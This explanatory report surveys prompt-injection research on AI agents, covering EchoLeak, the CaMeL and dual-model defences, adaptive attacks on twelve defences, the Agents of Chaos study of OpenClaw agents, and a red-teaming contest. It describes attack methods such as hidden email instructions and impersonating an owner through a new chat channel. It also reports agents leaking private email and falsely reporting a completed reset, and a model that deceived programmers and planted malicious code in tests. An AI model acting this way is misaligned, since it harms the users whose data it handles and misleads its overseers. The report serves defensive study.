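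Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, then published everything, including the prompts. They considered it unclear whether they had found a new vulnerability, since people already knew that prompts could steer a model. A clear-cut defence seemed unlikely after a decade of failures in related research. They also expected the number of users to grow by orders of magnitude, and publishing would let people act before that happened. Carlini later gave a similar reason for publishing flaws that are hard to patch. The drawback was that Bing Chat's existing users had no patch to protect them when the prompts were published.

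### What companies launched next

In March 2023, a month after the paper appeared, OpenAI announced plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to other services. On 2 May LangChain, whose software helps developers build agents, held a webinar on prompt injection. *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript* (Willison, 2023) lists two Nvidia researchers among the speakers. Ignorance of the problem therefore cannot explain much of what followed.

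| Launch | Date | What injected text could newly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | February 2023 | What a user learns from a search or a web page |
| ChatGPT plug-ins | March 2023 | Other companies' services |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, for businesses | November 2023 | A company's email and documents |
| Anthropic's computer-using model, in beta | October 2024 | Anything the model can click or type |
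| Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools | November 2024 | Any connected tool or database |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Websites where the agent acts for the user |
| ChatGPT Atlas, a browser | October 2025 | The browser a person uses every day |
| OpenClaw, an open-source agent | By March 2026 | Files, workplace chat and the operating system |

Developers gave their agents more power while they still doubted the models. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers wrote that they had yet to study whether models could become "sufficiently robust to enable high-stakes agentic applications" (quoted in Willison, *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*). When OpenAI launched Atlas 18 months later, its announcement mostly referred readers to a document about an earlier product. Willison complained about this, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, later discussed prompt injection by name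 and acknowledged that it remained unsolved (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*).

### EchoLeak

Greshake and colleagues had wanted to test Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, but had no access to it. Almost two years later, researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months examining the product and found a flaw they called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions and, when the employee later asked Copilot a question, receive confidential data from the employee's files. The employee did not have to click on anything.

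Microsoft had prepared for prompt injection, but Aim's researchers got past all three defenses described in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025): a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that blocked content from unapproved sites.

The disclosure took five months:

- **January 2025:** Aim found the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft.
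- **April:** Microsoft attempted a first fix. The record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the flaw's official number was reserved on 9 April.
- **May:** Microsoft discovered further problems and deployed a fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.
- **11 June:** Microsoft and Aim published.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the record lists no known exploitation. By the usual standard this was a successful coordinated disclosure, but it took well over 90 days. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and teach them about a new kind of vulnerability. Yet a paper published two years earlier had described this kind of attack and named Copilot as a likely target. Microsoft's security filters reflected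 that knowledge, but apparently not everyone who had to repair the product had it.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection leaked data from an AI system in real use. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already demonstrated a leak from Google's NotebookLM in April 2024, so EchoLeak's novelty was that the victim did nothing unusual. Both leaks relied on applications that load images automatically. Willison had warned about this route in April 2023, but NotebookLM was still vulnerable to it a year later. Microsoft had tried to block it, but EchoLeak bypassed its protections.

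### A planner that never reads the mail

Along with his warning, Willison (2023) proposed a design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that splits an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives text from strangers. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes information between them.

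Suppose a user asks Tally to pay the latest invoice. The privileged model has the controller fetch the invoice and store it under a label such as INVOICE-1. It then has the quarantined model find the amount and the account number, which the controller stores as AMOUNT-1 and ACCOUNT-1. The privileged model issues a command to pay AMOUNT-1 to ACCOUNT-1 without reading either value, and the controller fills them in. Hidden text in the invoice cannot make the privileged model email the firm's customer list, because the privileged model never receives the text.

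Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build, one mistake in the controller could let untrusted text through, and a user could still paste in a malicious message. He did not notice another flaw. Hidden text can make the quarantined model return a thief's account number, and the privileged model will then send the planned payment there.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out this flaw in 2025 and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Because ACCOUNT-1 came from an invoice, the interpreter marks it as untrusted. Before calling a tool, the interpreter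 checks the values against a policy, such as one that lets Tally pay only accounts already on the firm's list. If the account is new, the system asks a person.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), separating the models stops an attacker from changing which actions the agent takes, and tracking the values stops an attacker from changing what those actions are applied to. Neither defence depends on a model recognising an attack, so clever wording alone should not defeat them.

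The CaMeL paper nevertheless says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Somebody has to write and update the policies, and people will learn to click "yes" without reading if a policy requires their approval too often. An attacker can still corrupt information that the policy allows through, such as the wording of a summary.

### What the protection costs

Researchers usually use AgentDojo to measure how much a defense against prompt injection reduces an agent's usefulness. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which some of the data contain injected instructions. Researchers count how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.

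CaMeL stops almost every attack in these tests, but estimates of how many tasks it can complete vary widely. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces earlier results in which one attack in 963 succeeded when CaMeL used OpenAI's o4-mini, and none when it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the subject. With Gemini, it completed about half of the tasks in three subjects, but only 1.4% of the travel tasks.

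*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL against 629 attacks. None succeeded, but CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on. Both papers propose competing systems and had to adapt CaMeL to their own tests, so these figures may understate what a careful developer could achieve with it.

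Part of the difficulty is that CaMeL's planner must write a program to handle a tool's result before anyone has seen it, so it needs to know the result's format in advance. An ordinary agent can look at the result before deciding what to do next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL worked reasonably well only after developers added this information to every tool description, which they need to do only once for each set of tools.

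Planning is harder for an agent that operates a computer, because the planner must allow for many possible screens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the system to such agents anyway. Running 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, cost $5.40 in model fees, or about 32 cents a task. An extra check on the structure of web pages roughly doubled the cost. The agent left some tasks unfinished, which would matter more to many businesses than the fees.

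Some of the lost tasks cannot be recovered safely. *The LLMbda Calculus* cites the developers of another system, who found that many AgentDojo tasks involve information flows that "no secure policy would admit". If a user tells an agent to do whatever an email asks, no design can both obey the user and ignore the email. The system can ask the user, but that brings back the problem of tired people clicking "yes".

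### Agents that can do less

Since a secure agent for every purpose seemed out of reach, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, asked which useful agents developers could already build safely. The team included people from IBM, Google and several universities. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that apply the rule to different degrees:

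| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu and never sees the results | Very little, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Change the contents, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
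| Two models | The planner handles labels in place of untrusted text | Change the value behind a label |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change values, unless a policy blocks them |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten applications, and how much usefulness an agent loses when it is restricted depends on its task. A customer service chatbot that only links to an order or a settings page loses almost none when limited to a fixed menu of actions, but a programming agent loses a lot. In the safest version of the programming agent they considered, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a bare list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most, so the agent never sees the explanations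 or examples that a programmer would want.

Tally is closer to the chatbot. It needs a payee, an amount and an order number from each invoice, and its developer could restrict all three to a strict format and check the payee against a list. These limits would not work for a general assistant that has to read any text and do any task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought such agents were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depended on current language models.

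### Twelve defences that failed

Many developers preferred defences that did not restrict what their agents could do. They wrote firmer instructions, trained models on examples of attacks or added filters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attackers' success rates against most of them had originally been reported as near zero. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

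The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. In one method, a language model wrote an injection and repeatedly revised it using a score of how close it came to succeeding. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two methods that emphasise the user's real instructions had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks, but let through over 95% in these tests. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants, as a group, succeeded every time.

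Measured attack success against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, depends heavily on the test. Attacks succeeded about 2% of the time on AgentDojo and 9% on *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses more open-ended tasks and stronger injections. An adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

The attackers in these tests were determined and had plenty of computing power, and some could see a filter's confidence scores. The results therefore do not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop unsophisticated attacks. The researchers also did not test CaMeL, which several of them had helped to design, so their finding that filters and training are weak is not evidence that CaMeL is strong.

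The failures show an unwelcome effect of publishing attacks. After researchers released collections of injected text, defenders trained and tested against them and mistook success against those attacks for security. Nasr and colleagues still favoured publishing more. They conceded that people could misuse their attack methods, but argued that withholding them would be more dangerous because companies would keep deploying defences that only appeared to work.

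Newer defences enforce rules outside the model with less loss of usefulness. *Kairos* (2026) blocks an injected action, notifies the agent that the rest of the user's request is still valid, and lets it continue. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1% while under attack, compared with 55.5% without the defence. These results are promising, but the twelve failed defences had also done well on benchmarks, and a 2.7% success rate is still high for an agent that handles thousands of emails from strangers.

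### Ignored, heeded or redirected?

The harshest reading is that the industry was slow to act on the warnings, as the title of RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry's Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability* suggests. The launch dates support this reading. No major developer is known to have delayed releasing agents until it had a reliable defence, and Google's NotebookLM had a security gap that Willison had described a year earlier. Critics can fairly say that companies could have waited or given their agents fewer powers, even without a fix.

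But developers did work on the problem. Microsoft had three layers of protection around Copilot, researchers at OpenAI were training models to resist injection, and researchers at Google DeepMind helped to design CaMeL. On this reading, the warnings were early for agents but late for the models underneath them, because by September 2022 OpenAI and its customers were already building on models that took instructions and data in one sequence, and no other kind was available. The election officials and standards bodies that rejected flawed designs had an alternative. CaMeL did not appear until 2025, and it completed fewer tasks.

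The publicly visible changes to products are mostly limits on what an agent can reach. When OpenAI gave its coding agent Codex internet access in 2025, it let users restrict which sites the agent could contact and allow only requests that fetch information. Willison approved of the second limit but noted that the default list of allowed sites contained 71 entries, any of which might be used to leak data. Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft added options to keep outside email away from Copilot in some situations. Asking a person to approve risky actions was already the best available defence in April 2023, when Willison predicted that users would tire of it.

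There is little public evidence that popular agents use the two-model design or CaMeL. Chi's *The dual-LLM pattern in 200 words* explains the two-model design to corporate buyers on behalf of Archestra, a company in the field, which suggests some commercial interest. Companies rarely publish how their agents are built, so some may have adopted such designs without saying so. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison regretted that neither CaMeL nor the six patterns help end users, who cannot rebuild a product they have bought. They can only avoid giving one agent all three of private data, strangers' text and a way to send information out.

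The visible evidence therefore best fits the third reading, that the warnings shaped permissions and confirmations more than models. The lack of a fix for prompt injection largely explains why, but it does not excuse every launch. A company that can't make its model reliable can still decide whether to connect it to a bank account.

The warnings may also have influenced buyers. Gruss told Goldman in 2025 that every large company he knew was "terrified" of putting agents into regular use. But he was selling protection against the danger, and OpenClaw's later popularity suggests that many other people were not afraid. If some firms did wait, though, publication helped them in a way a private report to OpenAI could not have.

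In 2026 Preamble still advises companies to treat prompt injection as a basic fact about agents, and to limit each agent's privileges accordingly. That advice is easiest to follow for a narrow product that hasn't been built yet, such as Tally at the design stage.

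## What did researchers find when they attacked AI agents early?

Early research on prompt injection mostly used mock assistants with made-up data, or looked for one kind of leak in one product. In February 2026 a group based mainly at Northeastern University instead gave six AI agents working email accounts, a chat server and a computer each, and invited colleagues to break them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reported the results within days of the last experiment and presented them as an early warning.

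### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects the user's choice of language model to messaging apps, a memory, a scheduler and a computer's command line. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025 as a personal assistant for jobs such as managing a calendar and summarising email. *Agents Unleashed* reports that OpenClaw attracted wide attention in late January. Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where only AI agents may post, also attracted wide attention then, and registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks.

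Each agent in the study had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Four agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command on their own virtual machines, and some agents had administrator rights. They talked to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service.

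OpenClaw keeps an agent's memory and operating instructions in ordinary text files and feeds the instructions to the model at every turn. The agents could edit all of these files, so anyone who got an agent to change them could influence what it did days later in conversations with other people.

Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The agents acted less independently than their permissions allowed. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but the agents seldom used this to pursue a goal and usually asked a person for instructions. When an owner told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered until people restricted it to unread ones.

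### Three failures

Natalie Shapira emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash agreed and wrote that it would reply only by email, but then mentioned on a public Discord channel that the secret existed. She asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting messages, so it suggested partial remedies. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this twice.

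Ash then wiped the email program on its own machine and reported that the reset was complete. It could no longer use email, but the message containing the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, where Ash's owner could read it. The owner wrote, "You broke my toy," and reinstalled the program by hand.

A developer could prevent this accident by adding a delete function. The false report of success may be harder to prevent, and Shapira and colleagues found similar false reports in other cases. If Tally reported that it had cancelled a payment when it had not, the firm would base its next decisions on a wrong record.

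In another case, Aditya Ratan Jannali, a researcher who was not Ash's owner, obtained other people's email by complaining. Jannali had sent Ash a message that arrived empty because of a technical fault. On Discord, Jannali rejected every solution Ash proposed and accused it of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised. Jannali then asked for a table of all the emails since the previous day, saying that time was running out and a list would be faster to search. Ash supplied 124 records with senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with Jannali. When Jannali asked for the text of the messages, Ash handed over nine unrelated emails.

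This attack needed no hidden text or technical skill. Jarvis failed in a similar way. It refused to reveal a social security number from its owner's email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number and the owner's bank details.

In the most complete takeover, a researcher gained control of an agent called Ash by impersonating its owner, Chris. Ash had refused to give the researcher information about other users and had referred them to Chris. The researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again, but Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed, and refused. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then followed instructions to delete its memory and configuration files, change its own name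 and give the researcher administrative access.

Putting the owner's permanent ID in Ash's instructions would partly solve this on Discord. This fix would be harder to apply to an agent that also takes orders through other services, which may not offer a reliable ID.

All three failures involved Ash, which ran on Kimi. Doug and Mira, the agents that ran on Claude, also carried out most commands from people other than their owner. But the researchers did not run the same tests on every agent, so the study cannot show which model was safer.

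Shapira and colleagues reported at least ten significant security breaches, but not all of their eleven main cases were vulnerabilities. In one, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and nothing went wrong. In another, Moonshot AI's service cut off Quinn's answers about Hong Kong politics without any attacker causing it.

### What the agents resisted

In five other cases, the attacks mostly failed. In one, a researcher asked an agent to post a fake system update on Moltbook. The update contained encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to post them. It also ignored the same instructions in a picture and made-up commands to switch off its safety settings. The researcher tried more than 14 variations of one approach, which used fake authority tags and role-play,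 but none worked.

An agent named Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher Shapira described the request as a harmless experiment. Another agent, Jarvis, which had already leaked its owner's bank details, refused to change the account number in the stored email, even though it shared a disk with the mail server.

Two agents, Doug and Mira, correctly rejected an impersonator's claim, but the way they checked it was unreliable. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. The agents checked this by messaging Andy's Discord account, which was one of the accounts the email said was stolen. If the accounts had been stolen, the thief could have given the same reassuring answer.

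Doug also warned Mira about Shapira, who had asked both agents to move files and list directories. Doug had refused, but Mira had complied. Mira replied that it would stop complying, but the researchers could not find the new rule in its memory files, so it might have complied again later.

The agents often resisted messages that looked like hacking and gave in to people who sounded hurried, hurt or entitled. One possible reason is that developers train models on well-known attacks. But the evidence is a few anecdotes from different agents, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

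### Counterexamples and failure rates

The researchers' method relies on the fact that proving a system unsafe takes less evidence than proving it safe. A single leak refutes the claim that Ash gives its owner's email only to its owner, while supporting that claim takes a great deal of evidence. Twenty people with two weeks and no fixed list of tests can find such a leak, and it may be one that nobody had thought to test for.

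A counterexample refutes a claim about an agent whether the attacker succeeded on the first attempt or the thousandth, so it does not show how often the agent fails. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates, and readers cannot calculate them from the paper because the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt.

One case shows why a failure rate would have been hard to interpret. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which Ash had to do certain things, such as try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instruction after each refusal, and Ash always complied eventually. The failure rate was therefore about 50% per request, but 100% for an attacker who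 kept trying.

A few refusals are weak evidence of safety. If the 14 variations of the fake-tag attack had been independent attempts with the same chance of success, 14 refusals in a row would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 19%. Several researchers had also failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them thought of opening a new channel.

### The case for an early warning

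Shapira and colleagues wanted to show how quickly an agent's abilities can become weaknesses, and to find unexpected weaknesses before large-scale deployment. They described OpenClaw as an early-stage system and said they did not want to criticise an unfinished product. They argued that existing benchmarks are too constrained to reveal failures that arise when an agent has a lasting memory, deals with several people and acts on someone else's authority.

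The researchers also distinguished failures that better engineering could fix, such as the missing delete function, from those that may require a different design. The constitution attack exploited a failure of the second kind, the model's inability to separate instructions from other text. Findings about missing or faulty tools can go out of date quickly. During the study, an update to OpenClaw repaired faults in its scheduler.

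The warning also came before the rules for agents had been written. In the same month, NIST announced an initiative on standards for AI agents that gave priority to identity, authorisation and security. The TLS 1.3 working group had shown that researchers can influence a standard before it is finished. It is not yet clear whether NIST's standards will reflect these findings.

### The maintainers' objection

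OpenClaw's maintainers reportedly thought the test was unfair. OpenClaw Report, an unofficial site, attributes the criticism to Steinberger and a colleague named Vignesh. The site quotes Vignesh as calling it "pretty disingenuous" to set up a program in ways it was not meant for and then claim to have red-teamed it. This secondhand report is the only source found for their remarks, so the wording may not be exact.

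The main complaint was that the researchers took an assistant built for one person and put it in a chat room with people trying to deceive it. OpenClaw's own documentation supports this point. According to its *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, so each gateway, the program that runs the agents, should serve only one person or a team whose members trust one another.

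Shapira and colleagues largely conceded this in a later version of the paper. In the first version, they explained that the agents had unrestricted access to the command line, but not that this went against OpenClaw's advice. In the revision, they say that the setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, and call it a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system".

The concession limits what the paper proves. Jannali and the person impersonating Chris both reached Ash through Discord, which OpenClaw advises owners not to open to people they do not trust. Those cases show that a shared agent can act against its owner, but not that a private one will. This limit applies less to the lost mailbox, because Shapira made her request by email, and any assistant that reads its owner's mail will receive messages from strangers.

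The paper also replies, more generally, that the researchers wanted to reproduce the conditions that agents in public use will meet. Owners do not always follow instructions. Tangermann, in *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, notes that nothing prevents several people from controlling the same agent, and cites a count by the security group Gen Threat Labs of more than 18,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to attack over the internet. The count suggests that many owners took risks the documentation warned against, though it does not show how many agents were shared. OpenClaw itself describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", which is a fair summary of the paper.

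The maintainers reportedly also complained that the study did not test a comparable product, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork. This would be a serious fault if the researchers had claimed that OpenClaw was worse than its rivals, but they needed no comparison to show that a failure was possible. The maintainers' other reported complaint was that the researchers had connected the agents to Moltbook, which was known to be insecure. None of the three failures described above depended on Moltbook, although Ash later posted there about the lost mailbox.

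### Was the study early?

OpenClaw was about three months old when the paper appeared, and the researchers called it an early prototype. They also wrote that such agents were "already widely deployed", citing Moltbook's millions of registrations. Both descriptions are accurate. The software was new, but anyone could download it, and thousands of people had given it access to their files and email, so an attack published in February 2026 came after wide release.

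Other researchers also found weaknesses in AI agents early. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, investigated attacks on OpenClaw in the same month. In one, security researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users can download from a shared registry. They exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it showed more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* lists further findings, including more than 300 malicious skills and an audit that gave OpenClaw 2 points out of 100 for security.

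The study came earlier for a different product, an agent that many people share at work. Companies were only beginning to use agents this way, and a firm that had not yet bought one could still decide to give each employee a separate agent. The researchers could not have helped OpenClaw's first users in the same way, because they had already installed it.

Publishing quickly also had a drawback. The first version of the paper reported that Ash and Flux had talked to each other for at least nine days after a researcher told them to respond to each other's messages. The revised version reports that they talked for about an hour and then ended the conversation themselves. The Decoder had repeated the longer figure. The error does not affect the main findings, but a few more weeks of checking might have caught it.

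### What OpenClaw changed

OpenClaw's version 2026.2.24 is dated the day after the paper appeared. OpenClaw (2026) announced in the release notes that the program's security check would now flag signs that several people were using one agent, and advise owners who intended this on how to reduce the risk. In the next version, OpenClaw revised its notices to tell new users that the program is personal by default and that shared setups need extra protection.

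The timing suggests a connection, but the notes on these changes do not credit the paper. The maintainers had also been fixing problems with shared use before the paper came out. Version 2026.2.15 fixed a flaw that could let one user of a shared agent read another's conversations, according to OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65*, an entry in an open-source vulnerability database. GitLab's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026) describes another fix, published on 18 February, for a flaw that could let messages from one session pass as the user's own instructions in another.

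In an undated change to the project's security policy, *docs(security): clarify shared-agent trust boundaries*, the maintainers added a section explaining that OpenClaw is a personal assistant and that anyone who can message an agent can steer it. The paper or the press coverage may have led them to add the new warnings sooner, but the public record does not establish this. They may also have written the warnings to answer the paper rather than because it had persuaded them.

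All these later changes warn owners about the danger without removing it. OpenClaw still does not isolate hostile users who share a gateway, and its maintainers close reports based on the assumption that it should. OLMo's developer had likewise changed the model card rather than the model. A clearer warning still helps owners who read it, particularly those who have not yet invited colleagues to use the agent.

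### A competition with prizes

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the numbers that *Agents of Chaos* lacks. It reports on a public competition that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the competition. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents based on 22 models, some of which were not yet on sale.

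The agents worked in 44 invented scenarios with simulated tools, so nobody could lose real data. One agent was a medical clerk that had the records of 100 patients and was told to discuss only the current user's records. Another sold insulin, and participants had to make it charge $350 a vial when the legal limit was $35. Participants could attack an agent by talking to it or, in some scenarios, by planting instructions in material it would read.

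Contest participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The average success rate was 12.7% per session, which could include many attempts. It was 100% per scenario, where one success was enough, because participants made every model fail at least once on every task they tried to corrupt.

Planted instructions worked far more often than direct conversation:

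| What the attacker wanted | Success by direct chat | Success by planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A harmful goal in place of the agent's own | 7.0% | Not tested |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates are worrying for agents such as Tally, which must read documents from strangers. They also suggest that restricting who can talk to an agent, as OpenClaw advises, does not protect against the more successful kind of attack.

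The organisers offered prizes worth $171,800 in total, rewarding participants for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break an agent. Paying by the number of successes encouraged participants to find attacks that worked almost anywhere and reuse them, and they did find such attacks. One template, into which an attacker had only to insert a harmful request, worked on 58% of the tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

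The success rates therefore come from a contest among skilled, motivated people who faced no risk of arrest and received immediate feedback, so they do not predict what share of criminals' attempts would succeed against a bank. Even comparisons between models need care. OpenAI's o3 entered late, after participants had spent weeks developing their attacks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the rate of successful attacks on it.

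After the contest, the team tried 4,700 of the strongest attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per task, the models failed on 20% to 60% of tasks. Most failed on nearly all of them within 10 to 100 attempts. This test was harsher than the contest because every attack had already succeeded at least once. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

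Zou and colleagues planned to keep the benchmark's leaderboard private and update it with attacks from later contests, partly to stop developers from preparing for a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues later broke twelve defences, which shows why this plan was sensible.

The contest could measure only the failures its organisers had thought of, because they wrote its 44 goals in advance. None of those goals was to make an agent destroy its own email program while trying to keep a secret. *Agents of Chaos* had no fixed list of goals, so it could identify that failure but not count how often it happened. A developer with enough time could use an open-ended search to find new kinds of failure, then measure them in a contest.

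### From attacks to causes

By 2026, AI models were doing some of the attacking. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied two widely used programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers were trying to solve a problem that affects any published attack. When an old attack fails on a new version of an agent, a tester cannot tell whether the developer has removed the weakness or the attack merely no longer fits the new version.

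Before designing an attack, the researchers' system has to state why the attack should work and what result would disprove that explanation. It keeps only explanations that repeated tests confirm. This produced 117 explanations, which the researchers grouped into eight families. Some applied to both agents, and others only to a particular combination of agent, model and task.

The researchers then tried the explanations on tasks the system had not seen, with only one attack per task. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier automatic method. Averages for individual benchmarks and agents ranged from 20% to 77%, so the overall figure depends heavily on which ones were tested.

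The researchers also replayed the attacks that the benchmarks' makers had already published. These succeeded about 37% of the time on average, and on one of the three benchmarks they did slightly better than the new method. Attackers would therefore not have needed an elaborate research system to cause trouble.

These figures do not measure how often the two products fail in normal use. Mao and colleagues ran the products with three Chinese models whose weights are public, whereas most customers use Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models. The results may depend more on the three models than on the software around them.

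The most useful result for developers is that explaining why an attack works can help them repair the agent. Each explanation identifies a condition that the attack needs, and the researchers' repairs were written to remove those conditions. On the benchmark where the agents had done worst, the repairs lowered the attack success rate by 41 percentage points, about 14 points more than the best general-purpose defence. A success rate alone shows only that an agent is weak, while an explanation that has survived attempts to disprove it also shows which condition to remove and lets testers check whether the next version still has it.

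## What does testing by developers before release catch, miss and cause?

The researchers who attacked OpenClaw had to wait until they could download it. The makers of AI models can start testing much earlier, and they invite some outsiders to help, but they also decide who hears about the results.

### From private test to public card

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through most of the usual steps in 2026, starting with tests by OpenAI's own staff. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the unfinished model. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the "critical" rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown vulnerabilities in many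 well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI released the model two days later, at first as a limited preview for businesses, so that they could deal with their own vulnerabilities before others had access (Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)). The same day it published its *Safety overview* (2026) as part of the system card, which describes the model's tests and known problems. On 22 September OpenAI (2026) updated the card to correct results from a health test that it had set up wrongly and to add results from newer versions of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

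The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its findings on Astra 6.1 on 28 September. In simulations, the model had created fake identities to deceive programmers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. Jackson (2026) recounts in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A business that adopted Astra on the first day would have used it for 25 days before these findings were published.

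| Step | Who learns the findings first | When the public usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | The developer | When the developer chooses |
| Invited outside testers | The developer and the testers, often under a confidentiality agreement | At launch, in summary |
| Government institute | The institute and usually the developer | When the institute reports, sometimes after launch |
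| Limited preview | The developer and the selected users | During the preview, if anyone publishes |
| System card | Everyone | On launch day, with later corrections |

OpenAI gave the public 27 days' notice that Astra might be dangerous if used maliciously. The warning helped companies prepare for attackers, but it did not cover how the model might misbehave when customers used it themselves.

### What early tests caught

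In August 2025, Anthropic published attack success rates during a limited preview that gave 1,000 paying subscribers an agent able to operate their Chrome browser. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the announcement, describes 123 test cases of prompt injection covering 29 kinds of attack. New safeguards reduced the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, and from 35.7% to zero on a smaller set of attacks designed for browsers. In one attack that succeeded without the new safeguards, an email written as if from the user's employer got the agent to delete the user's messages without asking.

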